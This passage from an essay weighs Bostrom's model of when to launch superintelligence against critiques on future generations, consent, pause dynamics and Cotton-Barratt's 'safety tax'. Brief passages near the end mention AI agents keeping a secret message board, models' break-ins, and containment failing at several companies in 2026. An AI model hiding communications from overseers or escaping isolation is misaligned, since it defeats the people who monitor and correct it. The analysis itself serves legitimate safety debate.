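At 20% risk, the pause gets no longer even if people almost stop dying. In the simpler calculation, halving the death rate lengthened the wait from months to years. The results differ partly because safety progress in this model slows sharply after 1.3 years, so a longer wait adds less safety. Bostrom also values each future year 3% less than the one before and assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good. Both assumptions give people a reason to launch sooner even when they are in little danger of dying. With a discount of 1.5%, the pause at 20% risk grows to 5.1 years. Better medicine from bounded AI therefore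 justifies a long wait only if safety research keeps making progress and people are patient.

Readers complained that Bostrom calculates how better medicine would affect the timing but never estimates how likely such medicine is without superintelligence. In the discussion, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline for people now alive, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress. He saw this as another reason to pause as late as possible, presumably because more capable AI would then be available to help.

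### What the model leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper counts people's well-being but not most of what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after they die. He expects that the average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse would be worth a chance of living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than name a percentage. He also argues that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which the paper does not discuss. The comparison with surgery is weak here, because a patient usually chooses the operation and risks only his own life. Bostrom replied to a similar objection by saying that one can study the trade-offs without settling who should decide.

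Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. On that reading, the simplest model would approve of killing 97% of people for certain if the other 3% each lived another 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, but anyone who cares even a little about future generations should prefer that outcome to a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the surviving 3%, about 240 million people, could have descendants.

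Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match, and that a lottery leaves some people dead and others with extremely long lives. These are good reasons not to treat the two cases as identical, but they also show that average life expectancy leaves out much of what matters. The reader pointed out that the same objection applies to the later models. For example, with a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's basic timing formula is still when the risk has fallen to 32%.

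Counting future generations makes the biggest difference to how long to wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) applies a similar waiting rule to the survival of humanity. The downside of waiting is then the yearly chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, wipes out humanity. The table assumes that the risk from superintelligence starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

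| Whose survival counts | Yearly danger while waiting | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| People now alive, with half the deaths | 1.25% | 10% | 6.6 years |
| Humanity, in a dangerous world | 1% | 9% | 8 years |
| Humanity, in Binder's example | 0.1% | 1% | 29 years |

Caring about humanity's survival can therefore turn a wait of months into one of decades. Even a small concern for future generations has a large effect on the wait. If people wait 6.6 years instead of 8 months without any improvement in medicine, those now alive lose about 4% of their expected years in Bostrom's model, but the chance of extinction at launch falls from 19% to 10%. The third row shows how the wait could change if bounded AI made plagues or wars more likely. Binder also warns that leaders who fear for their own survival will launch at a higher risk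 than is good for humanity. A new safety technique could then backfire by lowering the risk just enough to persuade them to launch.

Bostrom's earlier work emphasised future generations. He has said that the person-affecting view is not his whole position, but that he thinks it is worth exploring because it may be part of a more plausible ethics. He also observed that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who may live in the distant future. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* goes further and disputes the claim, which it traces to Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*, that risks to human existence carry extraordinary moral weight. Some readers also defended the focus on living people, arguing that otherwise a vast number of possible descendants would always outweigh everyone alive today. But a person can reject that conclusion and still think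 human extinction much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to living people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that policymakers might still draw from his numbers. Bostrom says in the paper that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself, and he conceded that people may quote it carelessly.

### Keeping the choice open

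Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that there is an "enormous asymmetric benefit in waiting versus rushing". If people wait, they can still build superintelligence when it is safe, and he expects almost everyone to share the rewards, but if they rush and it kills everyone, they cannot try again. His expectation that almost everyone would benefit is fair if the wait is a few years, but not if it is 50, because most people now alive would die before it ended.

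The strength of this argument again depends on what counts. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of containing a fatal flaw that nobody can fix, and one more year of tests would reveal it. Launching now gives people an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years of life. At Bostrom's death rate, waiting for the tests gives about 1,101, because some people die during that year and cancelling a fatal launch gives the rest only 40 more years each. If bounded AI offers them 80 years instead, waiting is slightly better, at about 1,123. If humanity's survival is what counts, the case for waiting is much stronger, because a year's delay reduces the chance of extinction by AI from 20% to zero.

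Real tests are less informative. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. Such tests can identify a very risky system but do not reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, he finds that deciding whether to launch or wait based on the results does better than fixing a launch date in advance.

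Waiting can also close off choices. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, including secret development and a build-up of computing power that makes progress explosive when the pause ends. A temporary pause might become permanent without anyone choosing that. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each generation of leaders may have reason to postpone the launch again.

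### A place to stop, or a stage on the way

The world could stop at bounded AI permanently or wait there while researchers make superintelligence safe. A permanent stop would avoid the danger of superintelligence for as long as the limit held. But if any constant risk of extinction remains, however small, humanity will eventually die out. At a risk of 0.1% a year, it has a 37% chance of lasting another 1,000 years. Binder therefore concludes that people should eventually launch even a very dangerous superintelligence. A permanent stop makes sense mainly if bounded AI and other defences can keep reducing the remaining risk, or if people find even safe superintelligence unattractive.

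| | Lasting stopping point | Stage used for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| What bounded AI has to provide | Enough benefit to settle for | Fewer deaths during the wait, and help with research |
| How long the limit has to hold | Indefinitely | Until superintelligence is safe enough |
| What could defeat the plan | The limit erodes, or other dangers add up | Research stalls, or someone ends the wait early |

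On Bostrom's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares, the best-known advocates of a ban, propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. A shorter delay would be easier to maintain, since a limit gets harder to enforce as computing power grows. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a rival initially needs 12 months to catch up, but under 6 after two years of full compliance.

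The best point to wait depends on how much developers have to invest in safety to stay safe at each level of AI capability. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who commented on a draft of Bostrom's paper, calls this the *safety tax*. He expects it to be low for early AGI, highest for mild to moderate superintelligence, and lower again for strong superintelligence.

He reasons that an early AGI would struggle to become powerful on its own. It would need a lot of computing power to run a secret research laboratory, and a company that watched for misbehaviour would have a good chance of catching one hidden among its own systems. A moderate superintelligence could do far more harm. By then AI might also have automated capability research faster than safety research, because a model's performance is easier to score than its safety. By the time strong superintelligence arrived, earlier systems would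 have helped work out much of the theory and practice of controlling it.

Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in this picture, but if it is right, mild superintelligence is about the worst level to cap AI at. People would do better to stop before the tax rises, when they could use limited AI to speed up safety research and help rivals coordinate, so that they are ready for the high tax when they go further. The events of July 2026 suggest that even at this early stage the tax may be higher than he expected. OpenAI's agents were far from superintelligent, yet the company cleared their secret message board without noticing what it was.

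The more serious difficulty is that the necessary research may require dangerous systems. Bostrom's windfall depends on having the finished AGI to study. In his scenario, researchers who have it roughly halve the risk in 1.3 years. If they could study only earlier systems and cut the risk by 5% a year, the same reduction would take more than 12 years. A cap well below AGI could therefore keep people waiting through the period when research is least productive.

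The AI that does the safety research may also have to be dangerous. Cotton-Barratt suspects that good safety research requires a kind of philosophical judgement about which directions are safer, and that AI may acquire this judgement later than the skills needed to improve capabilities. An AI that can automate safety research could probably automate much other AI research too, so a capability cap that rules out one may also rule out the other. Scientist AI is meant to help with safety research without acting on goals of its own, but nobody has yet built a full version.

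Some safety research can be done on existing models. Anthropic studied the recklessness of its existing models after their break-ins, and its newer models did better in a simulation of one break-in. But methods that work on today's models may fail on stronger ones, and Gan finds that limiting both risk and delay becomes harder if safety knowledge loses its value as models advance. Researchers could test whether the methods still work by studying stronger models in isolation before anyone else may use them. That would make the stage more useful, but the stage would be only as safe as the isolation, which failed at several companies in 2026.
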